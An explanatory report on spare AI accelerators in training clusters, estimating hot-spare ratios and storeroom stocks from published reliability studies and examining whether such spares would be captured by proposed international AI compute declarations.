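# Spare AI accelerators and compute declarations: how many there are, whether they would be counted, and what they could hide

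## What spare accelerators are and what a compute declaration counts

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. Accelerators break down, and an operator who runs thousands of them together keeps extra ones, called spares, so that one broken chip does not leave the others idle for long. Some spares are kept powered on in the racks beside the working chips, while others are kept in boxes in a storeroom or at a supplier.

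Researchers have also proposed international agreements under which states would tell one another, or an inspectorate, how much AI hardware they have. These formal statements are called declarations, and what they report is usually called compute. If a state truthfully declares every accelerator that its data centers are running, but also owns a few thousand working accelerators that sit idle as spares, has it declared its compute?

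No treaty on AI compute is in force, so claims about what a declaration would include rest on draft treaties, existing laws and arms-control practice. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but conceded that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. What a declaration would include also depends on physical details, starting with how operators package the chips.

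### Trays, racks and a common unit

Large clusters are built from nested units. NVIDIA's *Hardware* page for its GB200 system describes a compute tray, a removable server unit with four GPUs and two ordinary processors. Eighteen trays fit in a rack, a cabinet that powers and cools them and links all 72 GPUs. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that all five generations of Google's training hardware put four TPUs on a board. Since the fourth generation, a rack has held 64 TPUs, which Google calls a cube. A full pod of the 2025 chip, Ironwood, has 9,216 TPUs in 144 cubes.

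The part that fails is often much smaller than the part that operators swap. An Ironwood pod can run four large jobs of 32 cubes each and have 16 cubes left as substitutes. If one host computer with its four TPUs fails, the job can move to a different cube, leaving behind the 60 healthy TPUs in the old one. Anyone counting "failed" or "spare" accelerators has to know whether the unit is a chip, a tray or a rack.

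Chips also differ in speed, so adding them up requires a common unit. Scher and colleagues use the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which they set at 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Ironwood's peak at that precision is 2,307 trillion, so one Ironwood chip is about 2.3 H100-equivalents and one cube about 149. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the world's stock of AI chips, also uses H100-equivalents, but its *AI Chip Users Documentation* compares chips by 8-bit operations, with the H100 at 1,979 trillion. The two methods give the same result for Ironwood because its 8-bit rate, like the H100's, is twice its 16-bit rate. They would give different results for a chip without that doubling, so two states using different methods could report different totals for identical hardware. Both methods rely on the chip's specification sheet, so a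 chip in a sealed box has the same rating as one that has been running for a year.

### One failure, step by step

In a large training run, thousands of accelerators train a single model together and keep exchanging intermediate results, which engineers call synchronous training. If one server fails, the entire job stops and has to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026). Their paper, *AIReSim*, presents a simulator of such clusters from the University of British Columbia and Meta. It cites Meta's count of 466 failures in 54 days of training its Llama 3 models, or more than eight a day. Hardware caused 78% of them.

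When a job stops this way, monitoring software detects the failure, identifies the machine responsible and checks whether its hardware still works. If it does, operators often restart the job on the same machine. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovery methods, explains that this keeps the spares free for other failures. If the hardware no longer works, the job must either move to another machine or wait for the repair.

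*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system used by ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, that removes a faulty machine from a training job and wakes a standby. The standby has already run its self-tests, installed the software and gone into a low-power sleep, so it can join as soon as it wakes. The job then restarts from its checkpoint, and the other machines stay in place. *PHOENIX* (2026) presents a prototype that swaps in a spare in under 40 seconds without restarting the job, though the paper reports tests on no more than 512 GPUs.

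In the repair process that Pattabiraman and colleagues model, an evicted machine first goes through automated tests and fixes, then to technicians if those do not help. The simulator's default settings allow two hours for the automated stage and two days for the manual one (illustrative values, not taken from Meta's clusters). The repaired server rejoins the cluster, sometimes with the fault still present, and operators may retire one that keeps failing. Some repairs also require the vendor. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a report from IBM that hardware in IBM's AI clusters fails at a rate of 2–5% a month and that many of these failures need the vendor to fix.

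That leaves the standby pool one machine short. ByteDance's system adds another machine, which goes through the same self-checks before it sleeps. An operator with no other installed machine available has to use a cold spare, a boxed tray or server that a technician must unpack, connect and test.

An evicted machine may still work. Wan and colleagues prefer to isolate suspect machines quickly and look for the cause later. In one case their system removed six machines from a stalled job, and several days of stress testing then traced the fault to two of them. The other four were apparently working but were treated as suspect during those days. A state that left hardware "under repair" out of its declaration would therefore omit some working accelerators, even if it acted in good faith.

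### Where an accelerator can be

At any moment, then, an accelerator that a state or a company could call its own is in one of seven places.

| Place | Condition | What has to happen before it does useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Installed, powered, running a job | Nothing |
| Hot spare | Installed, powered or in low-power sleep, ready to take over | Software assigns it to a job |
| Cold spare on site | Boxed or shelved at the data center | A technician installs and tests it |
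| Cold spare in a warehouse | Boxed, away from the data center | Transport, then installation |
| Vendor-held spare | In the stock of a chip maker, server maker or service company, for a customer's use | The vendor releases and ships it, then installation |
| Under repair | In its rack or on a bench; possibly sound | Tests clear it, or someone fixes it |
| Uninstalled new stock | Boxed, bought to expand capacity | A building, power or assembly becomes ready |

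The boundaries between these categories are blurry. Uninstalled new stock is not spare, because the owner bought it to expand rather than to replace anything, but a pallet of new trays and a pallet of cold spares may hold identical boxes. Only the owner's intention separates them, and that can change. Ownership of vendor-held spares can also be unclear, because the customer may have a contractual claim on hardware that belongs to another company in another country.

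Network design affects how long new chips sit idle before they are used. Jouppi and colleagues recall that Google's third-generation TPU system was unusable until all 1,024 chips and every cable were in place. Since the fourth generation, each 64-chip cube has entered service as soon as its own chips and cables passed their tests. The same delivery of chips would have sat idle for longer under the older design, even with no one hiding them.

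### "Hot", "warm", "cold" and "spare"

Engineers use these terms inconsistently, so a declaration that used them without defining them would be ambiguous. ByteDance's "warm standby" is a hot spare by the table's definition. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026), which describes training on the Aurora supercomputer, calls its hot spares "buffer nodes". Each run starts with a few more machines than it needs and, after a failure, restarts using one of the extras.

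The meaning of "cold" also varies. In the *Cluster TCO Calculator*, a tool from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis for comparing the full cost of rented clusters, a spare is "cold" if the job must wait for the cloud provider to repair or replace the failed machine, which typically takes hours or days. This definition describes the customer's wait and doesn't specify whether the replacement is in a box or a rack. SemiAnalysis calls a spare "hot" if the job can restart at once, even if it restarts on a machine that was running a lower-priority job until then.

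Pattabiraman and colleagues divide backup servers into three tiers. The first is warm standbys, which can step in without a new round of scheduling. A job that needs 4,096 servers might receive 4,112, with the extra 16 as standbys. The second is a "working pool" of servers that stay powered and idle. The third is the "spare pool", the only tier meant to stay busy, whose servers run other jobs until the training job needs them. The spare pool has 200 servers in the simulator's illustrative defaults, so a treaty clause that exempted "spares" in this sense could exempt 200 servers in full daily use.

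*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses 73 days of training on a smaller cluster of 63 machines, of which the large jobs used 60. The other three were nominally spares. But operators often ran small single-machine sessions on machines with known problems to stop the scheduler from putting them into a 60-machine job. These machines were powered, in use and capable of computing, but the operators did not trust them with the main job, so they could be counted as working, spare or under repair.

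How many spares operators keep relative to their working fleets is a separate matter, and published figures for it cover mostly the hot ones.

### Facilities, chips or capacity

A declaration can take any of three things as its unit, and a boxed accelerator fares differently under each.

A compute declaration can list facilities. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names two violations that verification should catch, which are unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers, such as one that exceeds an agreed computing limit. Several of its methods detect a running facility by its heat, which infrared satellites can pick up, or by its electricity use, which analysts can convert into an estimate of the computation done. Cold spares are boxed, so they give off no heat and draw no power, and a list of facilities would miss them unless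 it also covered storage sites. Hot spares would be inside a listed building, but an estimate based on electricity use would understate the capacity of any in sleep mode. Of the paper's ten methods, customs records look best suited to boxed hardware, because importing GPUs leaves a trace whether or not anyone plugs them in.

A declaration can also list the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They argue that distributed training lets separate data centers act as one, that secret data centers may be hard to find, and that the supply chain is a good place to start counting because fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced chips. Owners would enter each chip and its location in a registry and update the entry at every sale. Because the registry would not depend on power, it would include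 spare chips still in their boxes.

Under the proposed procedure, states first report the data centers that house AI chips, then count the chips in those data centers, and inspectors check a random sample. This would miss a chip that went from the factory into a storeroom. Tracking chips from the factory onward would catch new ones, but according to the paper, millions of AI chips already existed in 2024 with no central record of where they were.

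A third option is to declare total capacity in H100-equivalents. This suits agreements that set thresholds, like the draft by Scher and colleagues, which applies to sets of chips above 16 H100-equivalents (whether a stack of boxed chips forms such a set depends on the draft's wording). But "capacity" can mean the hardware a state owns, has installed or is running, and worldwide those totals may differ widely. Epoch AI estimates that cumulative sales of AI chips reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with about 16 million in operation. The difference comes from an assumed three-month delay between sale and first use, not from a count of boxed chips, and a longer delay would widen it.

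Suppose the state in the opening example has 10,000 H100s (the numbers are invented): 9,000 working, 300 hot spares, 100 cold spares at the data center, 100 in a warehouse, 50 at a vendor, 150 under repair and 300 awaiting a new building. The figure it declares depends on the unit. If the declaration gives the capacity the state is running, 9,000 is a truthful figure. If it gives installed capacity, the figure is 9,300, plus any of the 150 under repair that are still in their racks. A complete chip registry has 10,000 entries, or 9,950 if the vendor owns its 50 and keeps them abroad. In that case, those 50 belong in another state's declaration or in nobody's.

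## How many hot spares running clusters keep

Published figures for hot spares range from less than half a percent of a cluster's accelerators to almost 17%. Operators with similar hardware can keep very different shares of spares, because the share depends on how much equipment a single failure takes out of service, how long repairs last, and whether the spares have to cover the whole repair or only the minutes until another machine arrives. A spare ratio should divide the spares by all the accelerators in the cluster, including the spares, but some sources divide by the working ones alone.

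### How failure and repair times set the size of a pool

Engineers describe reliability with two averages. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is how long a unit runs before it breaks. The mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long it then stays out of service, including any wait for a part or a technician. A unit alternates between these two states, so the share of its time that it spends out of service is:

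MTTR / (MTBF + MTTR)

In a large fleet, the same fraction gives the share of units that are down at a typical moment.

Meta's paper *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) gives numbers for this formula. It models a cluster of 73,728 GPUs, in four zones of 256 racks each. Each rack has 72 GPUs in 36 trays of two (NVIDIA's GB200 rack has 18 trays of four). In the model, each tray fails once every 20,000 hours on average, and each rack also has a separate rack-level fault once every 10,000 hours. Repairs take 24 hours.

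We first assume that a failed tray takes nothing else down with it. Each tray is then out of service 0.12% of the time (24/20,024), so about 44 of the cluster's 36,864 trays, or only 88 GPUs, are down at any given time.

A broken tray usually deprives a training job of much more than two GPUs. Some of the work of training a large model needs links so fast that the GPUs sharing it must be in the same rack, and a job set up for 72 GPUs per rack can't use a rack with 70. The job therefore loses the whole rack whenever any of its 36 trays or the rack itself fails. That happens 36/20,000 + 1/10,000 = 0.0019 times an hour, or once every 526 hours (about 22 days). With 526 hours as the MTBF, the formula gives 24/550, or 4.4%. On average about 45 racks are down, with 3,200 GPUs in them, although fewer than 300 of those GPUs are in a failed tray or a rack that has itself failed.

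A pool of exactly 4.4% would be too small, because the number of failed racks varies. A zone has 11 of its 256 racks down on average, but on a bad day it may have 15 or 18. With only 11 spare racks, a zone would run short more than 40% of the time, and in synchronous training a shortage in one zone stops the entire job. The model therefore reserves 8.6% of the racks, or 22 per zone. If racks fail independently, 22 is a little more than three standard deviations above the average, and a zone should run short about one hour in a thousand.

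A larger pool needs a smaller percentage of spares, because the average number of racks down rises in proportion to the number of racks, but the standard deviation rises only with the square root of that number. With the same margin for chance as Meta's zones, one pool for all 1,024 racks would need about 66 spares, or 6.5%, while a pool for 64 racks would need eight or nine, or about 13%. Even a very large pool would need enough spares to cover the 4.4% of racks that are down on average. Sharing spares works only if any spare can replace any failed rack. Meta's zones limit this, because some groups of GPUs exchange so much data that they may have to stay in the same zone.

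The spare ratio also depends on repair time. If Meta's technicians took 12 hours instead of 24, the same calculation would give about 5% per zone, and if they took 48 hours, it would give about 14%. Two operators with identical racks and failure rates could honestly report either figure, so a spare ratio means little without the repair time.

In a simulation based on failure data from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a job on 800 GPUs needed 20% extra GPUs if recovery took 40 minutes and 5% if it took five. The need for spares rises with recovery time, as in the formula, but the pool is larger than Meta's numbers imply. If trays failed as rarely as Meta's do and came back in 40 minutes, an 800-GPU job would hardly need spares. Either failures are far more frequent in the NCSA simulation, or its extra GPUs do more than fill in during repairs.

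### Why Meta's model prefers more spares

The layout with the highest output in Meta's model keeps 12.5% of the GPUs as spares, compared with the 8.6% above. The job uses 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack, and the other eight, in four trays, are spares. When a working tray fails, a spare tray in the same rack replaces it and the rack stays in the job. Entire spare racks then have to cover little more than rack-level faults. On average, only 0.6 racks per zone are down because of such faults, so four spare racks per zone are enough. They add 1.4% to the 11.1% already idle inside the racks, for a total of 9,216 spare GPUs.

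Quirk and colleagues rank layouts by goodput, the productive output of the whole cluster. They multiply the number of GPUs by the share of GPU time that goes into productive training, and then by two speed factors. One reflects the power available to each working GPU, and the other reflects how efficiently the model runs on blocks of a given size, where a block is the group of GPUs that the job gains or loses together. They compare six layouts of the same 73,728 GPUs:

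| GPUs per block | Spares inside blocks | Spare blocks | All spares | Goodput (GPUs' worth of work) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 working | 0% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 59,821 |
| 64 working, 8 spare | 11.1% | 1.4% | 12.5% | 61,134 |
| 36 working | 0% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 56,110 |
| 32 working, 4 spare | 11.1% | 1.0% | 12.1% | 57,330 |
| 18 working | 0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 49,912 |
| 16 working, 2 spare | 11.1% | 0.9% | 12.0% | 50,307 |

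Smaller blocks need fewer spares because a failed tray leaves fewer healthy GPUs idle. With 18-GPU blocks and no spares inside them, the reserve falls to 2.6%. But spreading the model's most communication-heavy work across small blocks slows training, and goodput drops by about a sixth. An operator who wanted to maximize training would therefore not choose this layout, even though it leaves the fewest GPUs idle.

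The first two rows are closer. Holding back eight GPUs per rack leaves 64,512 at work, 2,880 fewer than the 67,392 with whole-rack blocks, yet goodput is 2.2% higher. Part of the explanation is lost time. In a cluster this large, some tray or rack fails about every half hour. Each failure that hits the job sets it back about nine minutes, because it has to detect the fault, restart and repeat the work done since the last checkpoint. The productive share of all GPU time is therefore below 70% in every layout. It is 68.8% with whole-rack blocks and 68.5% with spares inside the racks, even though the second figure already counts the extra idle GPUs as unproductive. The working GPUs must therefore be losing less time to waiting, checkpoints and repeated steps.

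Power explains the rest. Idle spares use little of the power that a rack may draw, so the operator can raise the limit for the 64 GPUs at work. If the eight spares drew nothing at all, each working GPU could have 12.5% more power. In the model the working GPUs run 3.4% faster, a smaller gain, since speed doesn't rise in proportion to power. Without that 3.4%, goodput would be about 59,100, slightly below the layout that has only spare racks. So the case for 12.5% depends on what the working GPUs can do with the spares' electricity. (It also means that a rack with eight idle GPUs can draw as much power as a fully busy one, which matters if inspectors use power readings as evidence.)

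Failures alone can't justify four spare trays in every rack. At Meta's failure rates, the average rack has 0.04 trays down, and two trays are down together less than 0.1% of the time, so one spare tray would nearly always be enough. The choice of four probably has more to do with leaving 64 in use, because a model is easier to divide evenly by a power of two. The other layouts with spares inside the blocks also leave a power of two in use, either 32 or 16.

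As a result, most of the spares in the preferred layout are healthy at any moment. About 265 of the 73,728 GPUs are out of service because of a problem with their own tray or rack, which leaves nearly 9,000 working accelerators installed and idle. If a state declared only the capacity it was running, the declaration would omit an eighth of this cluster, even if the state was not trying to hide anything.

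Layout can also leave hardware idle. If the software needs working racks in multiples of some group size, the operator has to round down the number of racks a job uses. Suppose the group size is 16 (an invented value). If a zone has 234 racks left after setting aside 22 spares, the job can use 224 of them and the other ten stand idle. Quirk and colleagues call such equipment stranded. In their model, halving the block size roughly halves the number of spare blocks but can strand enough capacity to cancel the saving. Stranded racks are installed, healthy and unneeded, and someone walking through the building could not tell them from spares.

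The best layout also changes with reliability and repair speed. If only productive GPU time counts and both speed factors are left out, 36-GPU blocks without internal spares are best over most of the range that Quirk and colleagues examined. Once they add the speed advantage of large blocks, the best layout is always one of the two with 72-GPU blocks. At Meta's failure and repair rates, the 72-GPU layout without internal spares is better until the power gain is included, which puts the one with spares ahead. The 2.2% advantage is small and rests on a 3.4% estimate, and a different chip or power limit could reverse it.

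Other network designs might avoid much of this waste. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) proposes linking GPUs through transceivers that can switch optical paths, and reports a GPU waste ratio less than a tenth of that of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks or Google's fourth-generation TPU system. The design is still a research proposal, and operators are buying 72-GPU racks.

All of Meta's figures come from a model of a production design, not a survey of its data centers, so they don't establish that any existing Meta cluster keeps 12.5% of its GPUs idle. Quirk and colleagues present the failure rates as Meta's production parameters and report that the model guides the design of Meta's training clusters. They checked the model against a separate simulator, which agreed to within 1% on productive GPU time. But both programs used identical assumptions, so the agreement confirms the mathematics without testing the inputs.

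### Pools that cover only the next failure

ByteDance's standby pool is much smaller because it serves a narrower purpose. Wan and colleagues estimate each machine's daily failure rate from past data, then use a binomial distribution to calculate how many machines are likely to fail at once. They size the pool to cover the 99th percentile of simultaneous failures, so it should fall short no more than 1% of the time. In their tests, with 16 GPUs per machine, this gave two standbys for a job on 128 machines, two for 256, three for 512 and four for 1,024. The standbys' share of all machines falls from 1.5% for the smallest job to 0.4% for the largest.

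A failure probability of about 0.12% per machine per day, back-calculated from the four pool sizes, reproduces all of them. At that rate, a job on 1,024 machines loses an average of 1.2 machines a day, and the other three or so standbys are margin. The job on 128 machines loses an average of one machine a week but still needs two standbys. Meta's zones show the same effect of scale, but it is much stronger here because average daily losses are so low that nearly the whole pool is margin.

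Four standbys per 1,024 machines don't have to cover repairs that take days, because ByteDance's system refills the pool as soon as it uses one. If a job loses more machines than the pool holds, the system finds the rest elsewhere in the cluster and prepares them before training restarts. Wan and colleagues include a case in which a network switch failure disables 32 machines, eight times the largest pool. The binomial model can't produce such an event at any realistic rate, because it assumes that machines fail independently. One of the cautious evictions described earlier removed six machines at once, which would also exceed the largest pool. The 0.4% therefore measures only the machines that are ready to start immediately. The cluster's total reserve must be larger, but the pool sizes don't show by how much.

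Lao, Gao and colleagues (2026) go further and argue in *TrainMover* that one or two standbys are usually enough. Their system, developed at Alibaba and two US universities, prepares a standby to replace any machine in the job. Before any failure, the standby loads the model and runs a trial training step alone, using recorded messages in place of the other machines' replies. Machines in a large job have at most three roles (the first, middle and last stages of the model), so the standby can run a trial step for each. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, a standby took less than 30 seconds to replace a machine that had failed unexpectedly.

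The economic argument for hot spares is that they reduce downtime. In a synchronous job every GPU waits while one machine restarts, so a few minutes saved per failure add up across the cluster. For a job on about 32,000 GPUs, Lao and colleagues calculate that a single eight-GPU standby cuts recovery from 4.45 minutes to 20 seconds, which is worth as much as adding 2,400 GPUs. They project that at around 8,000 GPUs the standby reduces wasted GPU time by 36% compared with the same system without one. At 1,000 GPUs, failures are rare enough that the idle standby made the waste slightly higher than that of two rival systems, so an operator of a small cluster might reasonably keep no standby.

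Lao and colleagues reason that two machines almost never fail at the same moment. This is convincing for medium-sized jobs but less so for the largest. After a failure, the operator has to prepare a new standby, which takes about as long as a normal start (4.45 minutes for 8,192 GPUs, by their figures). With about 8,000 GPUs and a failure every three hours, the chance of a second failure during that time is only 2–3%. If failures rise in proportion to size, a job on 128,000 GPUs has one every 11 minutes, and the chance rises to about a third. They still project a 55% saving at that size from a single standby, but an operator would have good reason to keep several.

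A single standby also needs other machines to replace it once it is used. If eight failures a day each took a machine away for Meta's 24 hours, eight machines would be out of service on average, and the operator would have to refill the standby position eight times a day. Many failures need a shorter repair or none, but the standby must still be replaced each time, and Lao and colleagues assume that "elastic" machines are available in the cluster for this. Their figure of one or two standbys is therefore the number of machines that must be ready within seconds, while Meta's 9,216 spares are the hardware a cluster needs to keep the job running during repairs.

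The simulator from the University of British Columbia and Meta separates these layers. For a job that needs 4,096 servers, Pattabiraman and colleagues tried working pools of 4,112, 4,128, 4,160 and 4,192 servers, which is 16 to 96 more than the job needs. They conclude that more than 32 extra servers would bring no benefit, but they give the resulting pool as 4,160, which has 64 extra. The spare ratio is 0.8% with 32 extra servers and 1.5% with 64. If the 200 busy servers in the "spare pool" also count, it rises to 5% or 6%. The paper calls all of these values hypothetical, so they are not evidence of what Meta keeps, but they show how much the ratio depends on which layers are counted.

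In the same simulations, total training time depended mainly on how long the job took to recover from a failure and how long it waited to take a server from another job. Changing the failure rates or repair times had little effect. Pattabiraman and colleagues think this is because the simulated cluster had more spares than it needed, so they warn that the result may not hold for other configurations.

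### Reserves that come with the layout

Some operators set the number of spares by the network design or the size of the job, and show no calculation based on failure rates. Alibaba's published design for its training network, HPN, reserves 6% of the GPUs in each segment as backup, according to Lao and colleagues. wuql20, in *[Paper Notes] Alibaba HPN*, a blogger's summary of Alibaba's paper, lists the port counts behind that number. Each first-level switch in a segment has 128 ports for working hosts and eight for backups. Each host has eight GPUs and connects once to each of the segment's 16 switches, so a segment holds 128 working hosts (1,024 GPUs) and eight backup hosts (64 GPUs). The backups are 5.9% of all GPUs in the segment, or 6.25% of the working ones.

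The switch also has room for exactly eight backup ports. The 128 host ports and the 60 faster ones use 49.6 of its 51.2 terabits per second, and eight more host ports use the remaining 1.6. For a job on the same number of machines, ByteDance's 99th-percentile rule gives two standbys. The hardware is different, and Alibaba may have more frequent failures or slower repairs to cover, but the exact fit suggests that the switch's capacity influenced the choice of eight. Eight is also the most backups the design allows, and an operator could leave some of those places empty.

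*LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 Nvidia A100 GPUs in 60 eight-GPU machines, with four more machines in a separate backup pool. When a machine failed, the team replaced it with one of the four and restarted from the latest checkpoint. The spares were 6.7% of the working machines and 6.3% of all 64. The 64 machines, or 512 GPUs, look like a round allotment from which the team set aside four as spares. Training on 60 machines also required a batch size divisible by 15, so the team used 2,040 examples per step where comparable models had used 2,048.

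Two clusters described earlier fall on either side of that figure. In the cluster of 63 machines whose large jobs used 60, the nominal reserve was 4.8%, although operators didn't trust some of those machines with the main job. When Google's Ironwood pod runs four jobs of 32 cubes each, 16 of its 144 cubes, or 11.1%, are left as substitutes. As with Meta's 64 GPUs per rack, the number in use is a power of two, and the reserve is whatever is left.

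Large reserves are expensive enough that operators don't add to them casually. At the cloud prices that Lao and colleagues use, 16,000 GPUs cost $1.44 million a day, so keeping 6% of them idle costs about $86,000 a day. Coincidentally, they estimate that restarts cost a job of this size the same amount each day, even with a backup pool. Operators can reduce the expense by giving idle machines other work until a failure occurs, but this makes it harder to tell which machines are spares.

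Lao and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 among their examples of standby pools because Meta trained it on 16,000 GPUs in a cluster of 24,000. If the other 8,000 GPUs were all spares, they would make up 33% of the cluster. None of the failure rates in these studies would require a reserve that large, so most of the 8,000 were presumably used for other work.

### The ratios side by side

The figures below cover hot spares and exclude cold stock in boxes. Only the rows for LLM360 and the 63-machine cluster are counts of machines kept as spares for a real training run. The others come from models, tests or design documents.

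| Cluster or study | Spares | Denominator | Spare ratio | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, spare racks only (Quirk and colleagues) | 6,336 GPUs | 73,728 GPUs, working and spare | 8.6% | Modelled reserve for 24-hour repairs |
| Meta, spares inside racks (Quirk and colleagues) | 9,216 GPUs | 73,728 GPUs, working and spare | 12.5% | Modelled reserve with the highest output, including the power gain |
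| ByteDance, smallest test job (Wan and colleagues) | 2 machines | 130 machines, working and standby | 1.5% | Standbys for simultaneous failures, refilled after use |
| ByteDance, largest test job (Wan and colleagues) | 4 machines | 1,028 machines, working and standby | 0.4% | The same |
| TrainMover at test scale (Lao and colleagues) | 1 machine | 129 machines, working and standby | 0.8% | Machines ready within seconds, with others available in the cluster |
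| Alibaba HPN (wuql20) | 8 hosts | 136 hosts in a segment | 5.9% | Backup places in a network design |
| LLM360 K2 (Liu and colleagues) | 4 machines | 64 machines, working and backup | 6.3% | Backups in an actual run |
| Cluster of 63 machines | 3 machines | 63 machines | 4.8% | Machines outside the large jobs, some with known problems |
| Google Ironwood pod | 16 cubes | 144 cubes | 11.1% | Substitutes left over when four jobs use 32 cubes each |
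| AIReSim (Pattabiraman and colleagues) | 32 or 64 servers | 4,128 or 4,160 servers in the working pool | 0.8% or 1.5% | Illustrative simulation |
| Simulation on NCSA data, 5-minute recovery | 40 GPUs | 840 GPUs (800 plus the extra) | 4.8% | Simulated need, which the source gives as 5% of 800 |
| Simulation on NCSA data, 40-minute recovery | 160 GPUs | 960 GPUs (800 plus the extra) | 16.7% | Simulated need, which the source gives as 20% of 800 |

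## Spares in storerooms, at vendors and awaiting installation

Hot spares keep a job running while a failed machine is out of service, and cold stock covers the longer wait for new hardware from the supplier. When a technician replaces a dead accelerator with one from the shelf, the stock stays one short until the supplier delivers another. The number of spares an operator needs on the shelf therefore depends mainly on how many accelerators fail permanently and how long new ones take to arrive.

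### Sizing the storeroom

Suppose a fleet has N accelerators, and each year the operator has to replace a fraction r of them with new parts. If a new part takes L years to arrive, the operator uses rNL spares, on average, during one delivery period. Some periods are worse than average, so the operator adds a margin:

stock = rNL + z√(rNL)

The square root is the standard deviation of the number of failures if they occur independently and at a steady rate. A more cautious operator chooses a larger z. With z = 2.33, the stock should last through 99% of delivery periods.

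If an operator has 100,000 working accelerators and 5% need replacing each year, it needs 5,000 replacements a year. With 30-day resupply, it uses an average of 411 spares per delivery period and adds a margin of 47, for a total of 458, or just under 0.5% of the working fleet. With 90-day resupply, the average is 1,233 and the margin is 82, for a total of 1,315, or 1.3%. The margin is a small part of both totals, so extra caution adds few spares at this scale. Raising z to 3.09, which should cover 99.9% of delivery periods, adds about 15 spares to the 30-day stock.

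A smaller fleet needs a larger percentage of spares, as with hot spares. For 1,000 accelerators and 30-day resupply, the formula gives about nine spares, or 0.9%. The relevant fleet is the set of machines that a given spare fits, so an operator with five incompatible models, 20,000 of each, needs about 103 spares per model and 517 altogether.

The size of the part that technicians swap has a bigger effect. If they replace a whole tray of four accelerators whenever one fails, the 30-day stock is 458 trays, which hold 1,832 accelerators, or 1.8% of the fleet. Most of the accelerators in the trays they remove still work. An operator that can repair trays on site gets them back into stock sooner, so it needs fewer spares.

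The formula also assumes that the operator reorders as soon as it uses a spare. An operator that orders monthly, with 30-day delivery, needs enough spares to last up to 60 days, which is 889 instead of 458.

Delivery can take much longer than 90 days, or stop altogether. If a chip maker discontinues a model and an operator wants to keep its fleet at full strength for three more years, L is in effect three years, and the stock rises to about 15,300, or 15% of the fleet. An operator that expects export controls to cut off its supply faces a similar calculation. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory, an accelerator component, did not go to the four chip designers covered by Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components. Epoch considers this consistent with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory ahead of US controls. That memory was probably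 meant for new chips rather than as spares, but it shows that buyers build up large reserves when they expect deliveries to stop.

### How often accelerators need replacing

The 5% rate is an assumption. Operators' published figures mostly count failures, and a failure uses up a cold spare only if the hardware can't go back into service. As described earlier, many jobs restart on the same machine, and some machines operators remove turn out to have no fault.

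Interruption counts from Meta's Llama 3 training run give a rough upper limit on the GPU replacement rate in one older cluster. RDP's *The First 90 Days of an AI Cluster*, a buyer's guide from an Indian server maker, repeats Meta's figure of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. If every interruption had required one new GPU, the replacement rate would have been 17% a year. RDP attributes roughly 30% of the interruptions to confirmed GPU faults, which would lower the rate to 5.2%. That is close to the assumed 5%, but the 30% is second-hand, and not every GPU fault requires a new GPU. Meta published the counts in 2024, and operators have since moved to newer chips in denser racks.

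Two other figures are not measured replacement rates either. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (Hoffman and Smith, 2026), the summary of a conference talk by two Nvidia engineers, describes a 0.01% failure rate as "a daily guarantee" in fleets of more than 10,000 GPUs. If that is a daily rate, it means one failure a day per 10,000 GPUs, or 3.7% a year, but it looks like an illustration of scale. IBM reported a failure rate of 2–5% a month for its AI clusters, equivalent to 24–60% a year, but this covers hardware in general and includes failures that end in a repair.

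The table applies the formula to 100,000 accelerators at these rates. Percentages are of the working fleet, and z is 2.33 throughout.

| Replacements a year | 14-day resupply | 30-day resupply | 90-day resupply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (assumed) | 224 (0.2%) | 458 (0.5%) | 1,315 (1.3%) |
| 17% (if every Llama 3 interruption had used a GPU) | 712 (0.7%) | 1,484 (1.5%) | 4,343 (4.3%) |
| 24% (if every IBM failure used an accelerator, low end) | 991 (1.0%) | 2,076 (2.1%) | 6,097 (6.1%) |
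| 60% (the same, high end) | 2,413 (2.4%) | 5,095 (5.1%) | 15,078 (15.1%) |

The figures in the lower rows are almost certainly too high for accelerators alone. But the table shows how much an operator's claim about its needs depends on two numbers that outsiders rarely see.

Meta's model of hot spares also seems to rely on some cold stock. Repairs in the model take 24 hours, which implies that technicians either fix a failed tray on the spot or have another one nearby. The cluster would have about 16,000 tray failures a year at the model's failure rate. If one failure in ten required a new tray and the supplier took 30 days to deliver it, the storeroom would need about 160 trays, holding 0.4% of the cluster's GPUs. If every failure required a new tray, it would need about 1,400, or 3.8%. These would be in addition to the 8.6% or 12.5% kept as hot spares in the model.

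The replacement rate also changes as a cluster ages. RDP describes a "bathtub curve", in which hardware fails often when it is new, then rarely, and then often again as it wears out. A state could therefore have good reason to hold more spares for a new cluster than for an identical one that is two years old. Bad batches and faulty power supplies also cause failures in groups, which the formula does not account for.

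Planned retirements shouldn't be included in r, because operators usually buy a newer model when they retire old chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip sales puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia data center GPU at 3–6 years, so operators would replace between a sixth and a third of the chips in a fleet of constant size each year.

### A seller's rule of thumb

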